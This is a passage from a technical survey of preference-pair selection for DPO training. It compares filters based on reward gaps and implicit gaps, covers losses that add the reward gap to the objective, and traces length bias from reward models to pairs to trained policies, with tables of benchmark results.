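Their method first trains a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. The change in that model's log-probabilities gives an implicit gap for every pair, and a Skywork reward model gives the reward gap. Each gap m becomes a number between 0 and 1:

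$$p(m) = \frac{\mathrm{clip}(m, L, U) - L}{U - L}$$

Clipping replaces values below L with L and values above U with U. Deng and colleagues set L to −2 and place U where very few pairs have larger gaps. They then combine the values for the reward gap, p_r, and the implicit gap, p_i:

$$P = \frac{p_r\,p_i}{p_r\,p_i + (1-p_r)(1-p_i)}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule if both orders of the responses are equally likely beforehand and the errors in the two gaps are independent. A gap of −2 or less makes P zero unless the other gap has reached its upper limit. P is useful for ranking, but it isn't a calibrated probability. For example, if U is 6, a gap of 0 gives p = 0.25, although a zero gap favours neither response.

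Deng and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with 2,000 selected pairs from each and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the results, using the original AlpacaEval for UltraFeedback:

| Pairs used for DPO | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest reward gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
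| Most negative reward gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Combined score P | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

A negative gap means that the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one, so the most negative pairs mostly teach the policy preferences that contradict the scores. Results were poor for both kinds of gap, yet the training loss on these pairs fell about as fast as on pairs with large positive gaps. A policy learns a reversed preference easily, so a low training loss doesn't show that the labels are right.

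Neither gap was reliable alone. Pairs with large reward gaps did no better than random pairs on HH-RLHF, and pairs with large implicit gaps did much worse than random pairs on TL;DR. Combining the two filters avoided both failures. On TL;DR, the combination scored 17 points above the better single filter, but this result comes from one training run and 400 test prompts.

The combination matters less on AlpacaEval 2. Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of each dataset, and trained two versions of Llama 3 8B. "Own responses" in the following table means best-vs-worst pairs from five responses by the Instruct model, scored by PairRM. The figures are length-controlled win rates:

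| Selection | Base model, UltraFeedback | Instruct model, UltraFeedback | Base model, own responses | Instruct model, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Similar likelihood | 13.9% | 28.2% | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| Largest reward gaps | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| Combined score P | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
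| Full dataset | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

The combined score leads in every column, but it beats the better single gap by at most 1.3 points. It beats the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points. In its abstract, *Less is More* reports improvements of 3 to 8 points with 10% of UltraFeedback, which fits the raw win rates better than the length-controlled ones. With other models, the length-controlled gain ranged from 8.0 points for Mistral 7B to 0.2 for Qwen2.5 14B.

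The method also helped when Deng and colleagues sampled new pairs in each of three rounds. Keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 new pairs per round raised the Instruct model's final length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%. A large share of the new pairs therefore added little or did some harm, even though they were already best-vs-worst pairs.

### Keeping pairs with small implicit gaps

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) ranks pairs in the opposite direction. Using a model already trained with DPO, and the SFT model it started from as the reference, they calculate the implicit reward gap, h, for each pair and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest h. They argue that DPO weights each pair by σ(−h), so a pair that the model cannot yet separate produces a larger update than one it already separates well.

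The argument has two weaknesses. The weight in a DPO update depends on the policy under training, but Qi and colleagues compute h with a different, finished model. Also, at the first step of ordinary DPO, every pair has the same weight.

Their analysis also assumes that h is at least 0, since a negative h suggests a reversed preference. But the selection rule uses the signed value, so it selects the pairs with the most negative h first. If the model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, it disagrees with every label in the selected subset. This could easily happen, since the ranker in the RSO experiments disagreed with 27% of human labels on TL;DR.

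Qi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to compute the gaps. They tested the selected pairs by training an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B from Tulu 3, an open post-training project. Its length-controlled win rate was 2.6% before preference training and rose as follows:

| Dataset | Number of pairs | Smallest implicit gaps, 10% | Random, 10% | SDPO, 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
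| SHP | 385,000 | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

The advantage over random selection is about one point on each of the four datasets. A difference that small could be noise on one dataset, but it is in the same direction on all four. SDPO, an earlier method that favours large policy gaps and low reward-model uncertainty, never beat random selection here. Qi and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, selecting the 10% of pairs with the largest h.

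They also used the selected pairs to train reward models from Gemma 2 2B. Overall accuracy on RewardBench was higher than with random pairs for all four datasets, and higher than with the full dataset for one of them. On reasoning questions, however, accuracy was lower than with random pairs for three datasets. For RLHFlow, for example, it was 69.9% with the selected pairs and 75.6% with random ones.

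On SHP, the reward model's accuracy was 62.8% when only the lowest-ranked 5% of pairs were kept, 70.6% with 10% and 71.1% with 15%, then stayed near 70%. Wrong labels among the pairs with the most negative gaps would explain the poor result at 5%. A shortage of data is a less likely cause, because 5% is still about 19,000 pairs, and 7,700 pairs from the Skywork dataset were enough for 75.9%.

Changing the model that computes the gaps mattered less. Accuracy on the Skywork data was 74.9% with gaps from Gemma 2 models and 75.0% with gaps from Tulu 3 models, compared with 75.9% for the original choice and 71.9% for random pairs.

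### Measuring how far the implicit gap falls short

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, subtract the policy's implicit gap h from the reward gap g. The two gaps are equal at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, so g − h estimates how much the policy still has to learn from a pair.

Huang and colleagues found a problem with this difference in one of their own examples. A prompt asked what Zulu soldiers are called, gave a film plot that didn't contain the answer, and told the model to reply "No answer" in that case. The reward model scored a response that gave an answer 6.2 higher than the correct response. The policy's implicit gap was −5.5, in favour of the correct response. The difference was therefore 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a filter based on it would have ranked this mislabelled pair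 among the best.

They therefore take the absolute value of each gap before subtracting:

$$M = |g| - |h|$$

This lowers the example's score to 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. When GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair, it agreed with the labels more often for the top 10% of pairs by this score than for the top 10% by the signed difference. However, M doesn't distinguish a policy that strongly prefers the wrong response from one that strongly prefers the right one, because a large |h| lowers the pair's score in both cases.

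The implicit gap also needs a different definition here, because it would be zero for every pair if the policy were its own reference model. Huang and colleagues use SimPO's version, which drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. Before training, this gap shows which of two responses the policy was more likely to write.

In practice they divide the reward gap and the implicit gap by their standard deviations, then multiply the implicit gap by a weight α. They set α to 2.5 on the two datasets scored by ArmoRM, so an implicit gap one standard deviation smaller raised a pair's score as much as a reward gap 2.5 standard deviations larger.

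For the main test, they kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, from two public datasets built with UltraFeedback prompts. They trained mostly with SimPO and compared the results with those from a random 40%. The length-controlled win rate was 2.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 6.2 points higher for Gemma 2 9B, and the gains on Arena-Hard were 4.7 and 7.1 points, respectively. Selecting only by large reward gaps or only by small implicit gaps also beat random selection, but by less.

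A second test gave less consistent results. Huang and colleagues had the policy rewrite prompts, built new pairs from them and added the 10,000 pairs with the highest M to a base set of 10,000. With SimPO and the Llama model, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 43.8%, against 35.8% for adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, the win rates were 42.8% and 42.7%, respectively.

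They also prove that always training on the pair with the largest |g − h| needs less than half as many updates as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes that the rewards are correct and that the policy can adjust each response separately. It doesn't cover M, which uses absolute values to deal with incorrect rewards.

### Three pairs, three winners

A few invented pairs illustrate the disagreement. In these examples, all three methods use the same reward gap g and implicit gap h. The combined score uses L = −2 and U = 6, and both terms in M are unscaled.

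| Pair | Reward gap g | Implicit gap h | Deng and colleagues: highest P | Qi and colleagues: lowest h | Huang and colleagues: highest M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | **0.95** | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | **3** |
| C | 3.5 | −3 | 0 | **−3** | 0.5 |

Each method ranks a different pair first. Pair A has the safest label because both scores support it, but a policy that already has this implicit gap can learn little from the pair. In pair B, the reward model scores one response clearly higher, while the policy's implicit reward favors neither. Training on pair C would affect the policy most, which helps if the label is right and does harm if it is wrong.

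### How much of the conflict is real

Part of the disagreement comes from using "gap" for different quantities. A wide reward gap is evidence that the label is correct (see the discussion of reward-model errors). A small implicit gap, if computed from the policy itself, can show that the policy has not yet learned the preference. Keeping pairs with a wide reward gap and a small implicit gap is therefore consistent, and Huang and colleagues found that each criterion helped on its own.

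But these studies compute the implicit gap with different models. Deng and colleagues use a small model trained on a sample of the same dataset, and Qi and colleagues use a finished chat model. Neither is the policy being trained, so both gaps are more like scores from a second reward model. If such a score disagrees with the label, the pair could be difficult or the label could be wrong.

Huang and colleagues' implicit gap measures likelihood under the starting policy. Deng and colleagues' results are compatible with theirs on this point. The "similar likelihood" row in the AlpacaEval 2 table comes from pairs whose responses score nearly equally on how much the prompt helps to predict them. For the Instruct model, these pairs beat random ones by 5.5 points on UltraFeedback and 3.4 points on the model's own responses. The gain was small or absent for the base model. The experiments on refusals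 showed that near-identical responses can also cause harm, so similar likelihood is useful only when the responses differ in substance.

The datasets also differ in where their labels come from. When one reward model both labels the pairs and supplies the gaps, no gap is negative, and a filter on the gap cannot find pairs the model labelled wrongly. Labels from humans or another model can disagree with the reward model's scores, so a filter has more errors to remove. This may be why Deng and colleagues saw such large effects on TL;DR.

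Two results on UltraFeedback still conflict. Deng and colleagues found that training on the pairs with the most negative implicit gaps gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 82.9% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues also selected the pairs with the lowest signed gaps, but did slightly better than with random pairs. The studies differ in the model that computes the gaps, the policy, the number of pairs and the version of AlpacaEval. Deng and colleagues also removed extreme gaps before selecting. None of these differences obviously explains the reversal. A direct test would train the same policy separately on each subset, using one model to compute the gaps for both.

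### When confident mistakes are the best pairs

Newer work looks at which pairs produce useful gradients when the labels are almost certainly right. The researchers behind *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) used mathematics problems with checked answers. They added 2,475 new pairs to the cleaned set described earlier, with a small reasoning model supplying the wrong solutions. They rate a pair by the squared gradient of its loss divided by the curvature, which measures how quickly that gradient changes. If p = σ(h) is the policy's confidence in the right order, the ratio is

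$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p} = e^{-h}$$

The actual formula adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it from reaching zero. Pairs A, B and C would score 0.02, 1 and 20, so pair C is by far the best. For a single pair, neither dividing by the curvature nor adding the constant changes the ranking, which is the same as ranking by the lowest signed h.

The SAGE training method calculates the ratio separately for the chosen and the rejected response, adds the two and divides the sum by the total length. The curvature can affect the ranking in this calculation. SAGE also uses noise-contrastive alignment, a method related to DPO that gives each response its own term in the loss.

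SAGE computes the scores with the current policy and updates them during training. Updating matters because the rank correlation between pairs' scores early and late in a run fell below 0.5. A pair that is useful at the start may no longer improve the policy halfway through, and a filter applied once before training can't account for that change.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SAGE averaged 37.3% over eight mathematics benchmarks and five runs, compared with 36.1% for training on all pairs. The paired difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.008). In single runs, selecting by the highest current loss gave 36.3% and ranking once by gradient size gave 35.7%. These scores are too close to SAGE's to show whether the curvature term is worth including.

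SAGE's success is consistent with Huang and colleagues' reason for avoiding pairs like C. Strong disagreement almost always means the policy is wrong when a program has checked both answers, but it may mean the reward model is wrong when the label comes from one. SAGE also works best when it keeps about 40% to 60% of each batch of candidates. At that share it mostly removes pairs the policy has already learned, whereas a filter that keeps the lowest 10% concentrates on the strongest disagreements.

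A developer with reward-model labels could therefore filter for reliability first, using a wide reward gap or agreement between two scorers, and then favour the remaining pairs whose implicit reward gap is still small under the current policy. With plain DPO, the second step has to wait until training is under way, because every implicit gap starts at zero. None of these studies tested the two steps in that order.

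### Why DPO ignores the size of the gap

The DPO loss, −log σ(h), does not include the reward gap g, and all of these filters compensate for that. The labels could still reflect the size of the gap if many judges voted on each pair. With a gap of 0.1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 525 of 1,000 judges would prefer the chosen response, and DPO trained on all 1,000 labels would reach its lowest loss at h = 0.1. With a gap of 5, about 993 would prefer it, and the lowest loss would be at h = 5.

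A reward model's labels never split in this way. DPO in effect trains on 1,000 votes to none for both pairs, so the loss on each has no finite minimum, as with the perfect scorer discussed earlier.

Deng and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 and trained Mistral 7B Instruct for two passes on 6,000 pairs with large gaps. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected responses fell from about −600 to −4,600. The rejected responses fell by 3,000 more, which made the implicit gap 0.01 × 3,000 = 30. A gap of 5 already corresponds to 99.3% confidence. The model began to mix repeated or garbled text into some answers, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by more than ten points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass avoided the problem.

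SimPO subtracts a fixed margin γ from the implicit gap h and minimises −log σ(h − γ). Since γ is the same for every pair, it raises the target separation equally for narrow and wide wins. Filtering by reward gap helps in a cruder way, by dropping the pairs for which treating the preference as unanimous is most misleading.

### Putting the gap back into the loss

Three papers from 2024 instead add the reward gap to the loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, give each pair its own margin:

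$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{offset}} = -\log\sigma\big(h - \alpha\log g\big)$$

Here α controls the strength of the offset. If each implicit reward carries Gumbel-distributed noise, σ(h − Δ) is the probability that the noisy gap exceeds Δ. The logarithm keeps very wide gaps from producing huge offsets, though other increasing functions of g could replace it. The method did better than DPO at controlling sentiment, reducing toxicity and summarising, especially with few pairs. The offset changes the size of each pair's gradient, but the loss still keeps falling however large h gets.

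*Reward-aware preference optimization* gives the implicit gap a target. Nvidia's developers introduced it in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*. They turn the reward gap into a probability, q = σ(ηg), and measure how far the policy's probability is from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = q\log\frac{q}{\sigma(h)} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\sigma(h)}$$

The loss is zero when h = ηg, where η sets the scale of the rewards. If training separates the pair further than that, the gradient reverses and brings the responses closer together. The developers were concerned that DPO lowers the probability of good rejected responses that are only slightly worse than the chosen ones. They ran three rounds of this method after an initial stage of DPO and reported further improvements.

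Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues use a squared error in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = (g - h)^2$$

This loss is smallest when h = g. It doesn't need a "chosen" label, because swapping the responses changes the sign of both gaps without changing the loss. Fisch and colleagues argue that DPO on single labels drives the implicit rewards towards infinity and can push the probability of preferred responses towards zero. A finite target removes that incentive. In their experiments, distillation was more robust than DPO when the preference labels were biased.

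The following table compares the strength of the first update, measured by how steeply each loss falls with h at h = 0. Both α and η are set to 1.

| Loss | Implicit gap at the minimum | Strength at g = 0.1 | Strength at g = 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None (unlimited) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DPO with an offset | None (unlimited) | 0.09 | 0.83 | 9 |
| Reward-aware | g | 0.025 | 0.49 | 20 |
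| Distillation | g | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |

The ratio is the fairest comparison, since developers can rescale any loss through the learning rate. Compared with DPO, all three methods give pairs with wide gaps more influence relative to pairs with narrow gaps. This reduces the effect of most wrong labels, because labels are least reliable when the gap is narrow.

### New exposure to errors in the score

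Errors in the size of the scores affect losses that include the gap, but not plain DPO once the pairs are fixed. If a developer doubles every score, DPO trains on the same data, but distillation trains the policy toward implicit gaps twice as wide, which has the same effect on the target policy as halving β. Scores from a judge model aren't log-odds, so the developer has to find a scale by trial and error.

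Reward gaps also overstate the true gap, by a factor of two on average in the earlier error model. A loss with the full reward gap as its target would then train the policy toward twice the true difference. Setting η to 0.5 would correct the average in that model, but the right value depends on the reward model's error variance, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

Large labelling errors have more influence under distillation than under DPO. In the example about Zulu soldiers, the label was wrong and the reward gap was 6.2. DPO would give that pair the same initial weight as any other. Distillation would give it 62 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 0.1, and more if the policy already preferred the correct response. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to g − h, the same signed difference that Huang and colleagues rejected as a filter because it favoured mislabelled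 pairs. For pairs A, B and C the differences are 1, 3 and 6.5, so pair C has the most influence.

The reward-aware loss limits this, because its gradient is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Its target is still wrong for such a pair, and a policy trained long enough would approach that target. DPO has no finite target and would keep widening the same wrong preference, so the reward-aware loss may do less damage than DPO over a long run, even though it does more at the start.

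Fisch and colleagues address uncertain scores by distilling from a family of reward models that is likely to include at least one good model. The approach depends on the models making different mistakes. If they all learned the same bias from the same comparisons, distilling from the whole family wouldn't remove it.

Gap-aware losses may also help less after strict filtering. If a filter keeps only pairs with reward gaps between 4 and 6, the corresponding preference probabilities all lie between 98.2% and 99.8%, so a gap-aware loss treats the pairs almost alike at the start of training. These losses can distinguish more between pairs when the data includes narrow gaps, which a filter for large gaps removes.

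## Length bias: from reward model to pairs to trained model

Researchers have studied length more than any other surface feature of responses in reward models, and it is easy to measure at every stage. They can therefore trace length bias, a systematic error, from the reward model's scores through the selected pairs to the trained policy.

### How closely scores follow length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT's long answers, technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. Across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, score and length had average correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The labels favoured length much less, with the longer response preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of the pairs.

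Most training pairs kept a reward gap near zero throughout training. Where the gap was wide, the longer response usually had the higher score, even when the shorter one was labeled as better. Filtering out pairs with small reward gaps would therefore have kept many of these errors.

Newer reward models depend less on length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones, three from Skywork and one from AllenAI. They sampled 64 responses per prompt from a small Llama model and measured the correlation between length and reward within each prompt. They also tested how often a correct solution to a grade-school mathematics problem (GSM8K) outscored an incorrect one, then repeated the test after a language model had padded the correct solution from about 170 words to about 480.

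| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.297 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | +0.030 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.022 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.005 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.024 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

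DeBERTa has the classic bias toward length. It doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it scores padded correct solutions highly. The newer models have the opposite problem and often score a padded correct solution below a short wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for length. The penalty doesn't appear in the correlations, perhaps because ordinary samples seldom differ in length by a factor of three.

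Correlations pooled across prompts can also be misleading, because only the correlation within prompts affects preference pairs. On AlpacaEval, the five models' pooled correlations averaged 0.32 in magnitude, compared with 0.10 within prompts.

### How selection amplifies the correlation

If length rises linearly with score, the chosen response's expected extra length is the correlation multiplied by the reward gap, with both differences in standard deviations for that prompt. This is the same calculation as for confident wording in the earlier error model. Using the expected gaps for normally distributed scores, it gives:

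| Correlation within a prompt | Random pair | Best-vs-worst of 5 | Best-vs-worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (WebGPT, 2023) | 0.81 | 1.68 | 2.54 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| 0.134 (Skywork Llama 8B, AlpacaEval) | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| −0.061 (AllenAI Llama 8B, AlpacaEval) | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.22 |

Suppose the lengths of the answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 80 words and a correlation of 0.30 with reward. The chosen response is then on average 27 words longer than the rejected one in a random pair, and 85 words longer in a best-vs-worst pair from sixteen samples. If lengths are also normally distributed, the chosen response is longer in about 60% of random pairs, 70% of best-vs-worst pairs from five samples and 78% of those from sixteen.

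Filtering finished pairs by reward gap has a similar effect. Keeping the 10% of random pairs with the widest gaps would raise the average extra length from 0.34 to 0.88 standard deviations.

Some of this extra length may be justified. In the error model, quality and error contribute equally to the score, so if quality had a correlation of 0.42 with length and error had none, the score's correlation with length would be 0.30. Longer answers would then score higher only because they were better. A correlation alone can't distinguish this from bias, which is why Fein and colleagues padded solutions without changing the final answer.

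### What the policy learns from longer chosen responses

The DPO loss is itself sensitive to length. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 1 to the total for a 100-token response and 3 for a 300-token response. When the chosen response is longer, small changes per token can quickly widen the implicit reward gap. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length for a similar reason.

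DPO can also train a model to write longer responses than those in its training data. With five samples, independent random rejected responses and β = 0.1, the best-of-k derivation gave DPO a best-of-41 target. If reward and length have a correlation of 0.30, the chosen responses are 0.35 standard deviations longer than average, while best-of-41 responses are 0.65 longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park and colleagues, 2024) studied length growth under DPO, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that trained policies can write longer responses than those in their training data.

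Responses could grow longer with each round. If three rounds each reached this target and neither the correlation nor the spread of lengths changed, the average response would grow by almost two standard deviations, or about 155 words in the example. The growth may be smaller in practice, because training may stop well short of the target and a reward model's scores may stop rising with length once answers become very long.

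Reinforcement learning scores new samples throughout training, so it shows the effect that continued selection can have. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO against their reward models. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. By comparing responses of similar length from before and after training, they estimated that 2% of the reward increase on WebGPT, 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on RLCD did not come from length.

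They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. Simulated human judges preferred the resulting policies to the SFT model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, almost the same as with the learned reward models (58%, 58% and 63%). Picking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time. The judges were therefore not rewarding length alone, and PPO must have changed the responses in other ways.

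Response length grew much less in a recent experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using the Skywork Llama 8B reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. Average length rose only from 192 to 204 tokens. The reward model's weaker correlation with length may explain part of this, but training responses were also limited to 256 tokens, which left little room for growth.

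### When the data filter has the same bias

Choosing among finished pairs can reintroduce length bias. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied datasets in which each label concerns one aspect of quality. The researchers trained a small reward model for each aspect and kept the pairs whose labels agreed most strongly with the models for the other aspects. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained on 30% of UltraFeedback, selected this way, reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.1%, compared with 21.1% for all the data and 19.6% for a random 30%.

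Agreement between the reward models is weak evidence of quality if they are all biased towards long responses. The filter would then keep pairs with long chosen responses. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by balancing the training data for length and adding a length term to the reward models' loss. Removing both corrections made the selected data worse for training.

A flexible reward model could learn scores that cancel the length term, because the loss subtracts a multiple of the length difference from the reward gap during training, and the filter subtracts the same amount when it uses the model. Zhang and colleagues report that setting the term to zero reduced performance, so it may still help when the model is small or training is short.

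### Choosing shorter responses and limiting differences

The simplest remedies change which responses form a pair. Meta-Rewarding (2024) chooses the shorter of the top responses when their scores are nearly equal. In the eight-response example, it could take the response scored 2.1 instead of the one scored 2.9. Under the error model, the expected loss of true quality is only 0.4.

With sixteen samples and a correlation of 0.30, always choosing the shorter of the top two would reduce the expected length difference from 1.06 standard deviations to about 0.45. Some difference remains because the rejected response still tends to be short. When longer answers really are better, the rule somewhat lowers the quality of the chosen response, but the width of the band that counts as "nearly equal" limits the loss.

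The developers of LLM-jp-4, the Japanese model family mentioned at the start, cap the ratio between the lengths of the two responses in a pair, which removes the pairs with the most uneven lengths. A cap of one standard deviation on the length difference approximates this rule. At the average gap for best-vs-worst pairs from sixteen samples, it would keep about 42% of the pairs and reduce the chosen response's average extra length to 0.18 standard deviations. The chosen response would still be longer in 64% of the remaining pairs. The cap also removes prompts for which a short answer is inadequate and a full answer must be much longer.

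### Subtracting length from the score

Developers can also subtract a multiple of length from each score before selecting pairs. Whether this improves accuracy depends on why score and length are correlated. In the error model with a correlation of 0.30, removing all dependence on length raises accuracy on random pairs from 75% to 77% if the correlation comes entirely from error, but lowers it to 71% if the correlation comes entirely from quality. The possible loss is therefore larger than the possible gain, although the correction also removes a consistent bias.

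A correction for length bias has to compare responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested a published calibration method that fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average within-prompt correlation rose in magnitude from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork Qwen 0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23. Calibration also lowered average accuracy on GSM8K from 62.1% to 61.2% when the five models each chose the best of 64 solutions.

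A length penalty can also shift the bias to another feature. In the GRPO experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting:

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average tokens | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Average stated confidence | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
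| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

TriviaQA asks open-ended factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The strongest penalty made responses 17% shorter, but the policy also answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly and stated more confidence in its answers. TriviaQA accuracy at that penalty has a wide 95% interval, from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter responses leave out expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score poorly, but they did not test this directly.

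The experiment used reinforcement learning, not preference pairs. Selecting pairs with the same adjusted score would still push the model towards short, confident answers, though with less optimisation. A developer who checked only the lengths of the chosen responses would miss this. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies for reward-model biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

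### Changing the loss or the reward model

A length-regularised loss leaves the pairs alone and changes what the policy learns from them. Park and colleagues aim for the policy that would be best if every response's reward were reduced by α for each token. By the same algebra as for DPO, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(h+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where h is the implicit gap and |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from preferences that length can't explain.

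A single α can't suit every prompt. If the better answer should win by a reward gap of 1 but needs 150 more tokens, the target becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which favours the worse answer. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works and list the one by Park and colleagues among five where quality fell in at least one setting.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* instead changes how the loss calculates each response's likelihood, so that extra length has less influence. It reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter than with DPO, along with better performance. SimPO also averages over tokens, so a long response doesn't gain influence just by having more of them. Both methods make the loss less sensitive to length, but a policy can still learn to prefer long responses if they usually win in the training pairs.

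Retraining the reward model addresses the bias at its source. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often:

| Dataset | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

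On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance. On Stack Exchange, the reward model's accuracy also fell, but the PPO policy trained with it wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy. On RLCD, the policy trained with the balanced reward model won only 44%.

Another approach was to add training pairs that set an answer to the prompt against an answer to a different prompt, which teaches the reward model to reward relevance. Correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy, but the trained policies improved clearly only on Stack Exchange.

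Removing length information can be especially harmful when detail matters. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data or separating length from quality inside the reward model more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training. They average its internal vectors for padded and concise solutions, and take the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and v is the vector for a new response, the corrected vector is

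$$v' = v-(p\cdot v)\,p$$

The reward model then computes the score from v′. On padded correct solutions, AllenAI Llama 8B's accuracy rose from 56% to 76% and Skywork Qwen 8B's from 71% to 81%. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method helped less with choosing the best response. On AlpacaEval, responses chosen by the corrected reward models beat those chosen by the originals for four of the five models, with length-controlled win rates between 51% and 54%. For AllenAI Llama 8B, the win rate was 46%. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but DeBERTa accounted for the whole gain. The correction therefore helps most when a reward model has a strong length bias, so developers should test it on their own reward model before using it to build pairs.

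### Formatting, flattery and confidence

Other features of a response can bias the pairs in the same way, if the policy's samples differ in them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as potential reward-model biases alongside length, and counts how often each occurs in order to correct for them.

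Fein and colleagues found strong biases towards confident wording in reward models. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a direct wrong answer fell by an average of 23 percentage points. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time. If a policy sometimes hedges correct answers, best-vs-worst selection with this reward model could choose a confident mistake and reject the correct response.

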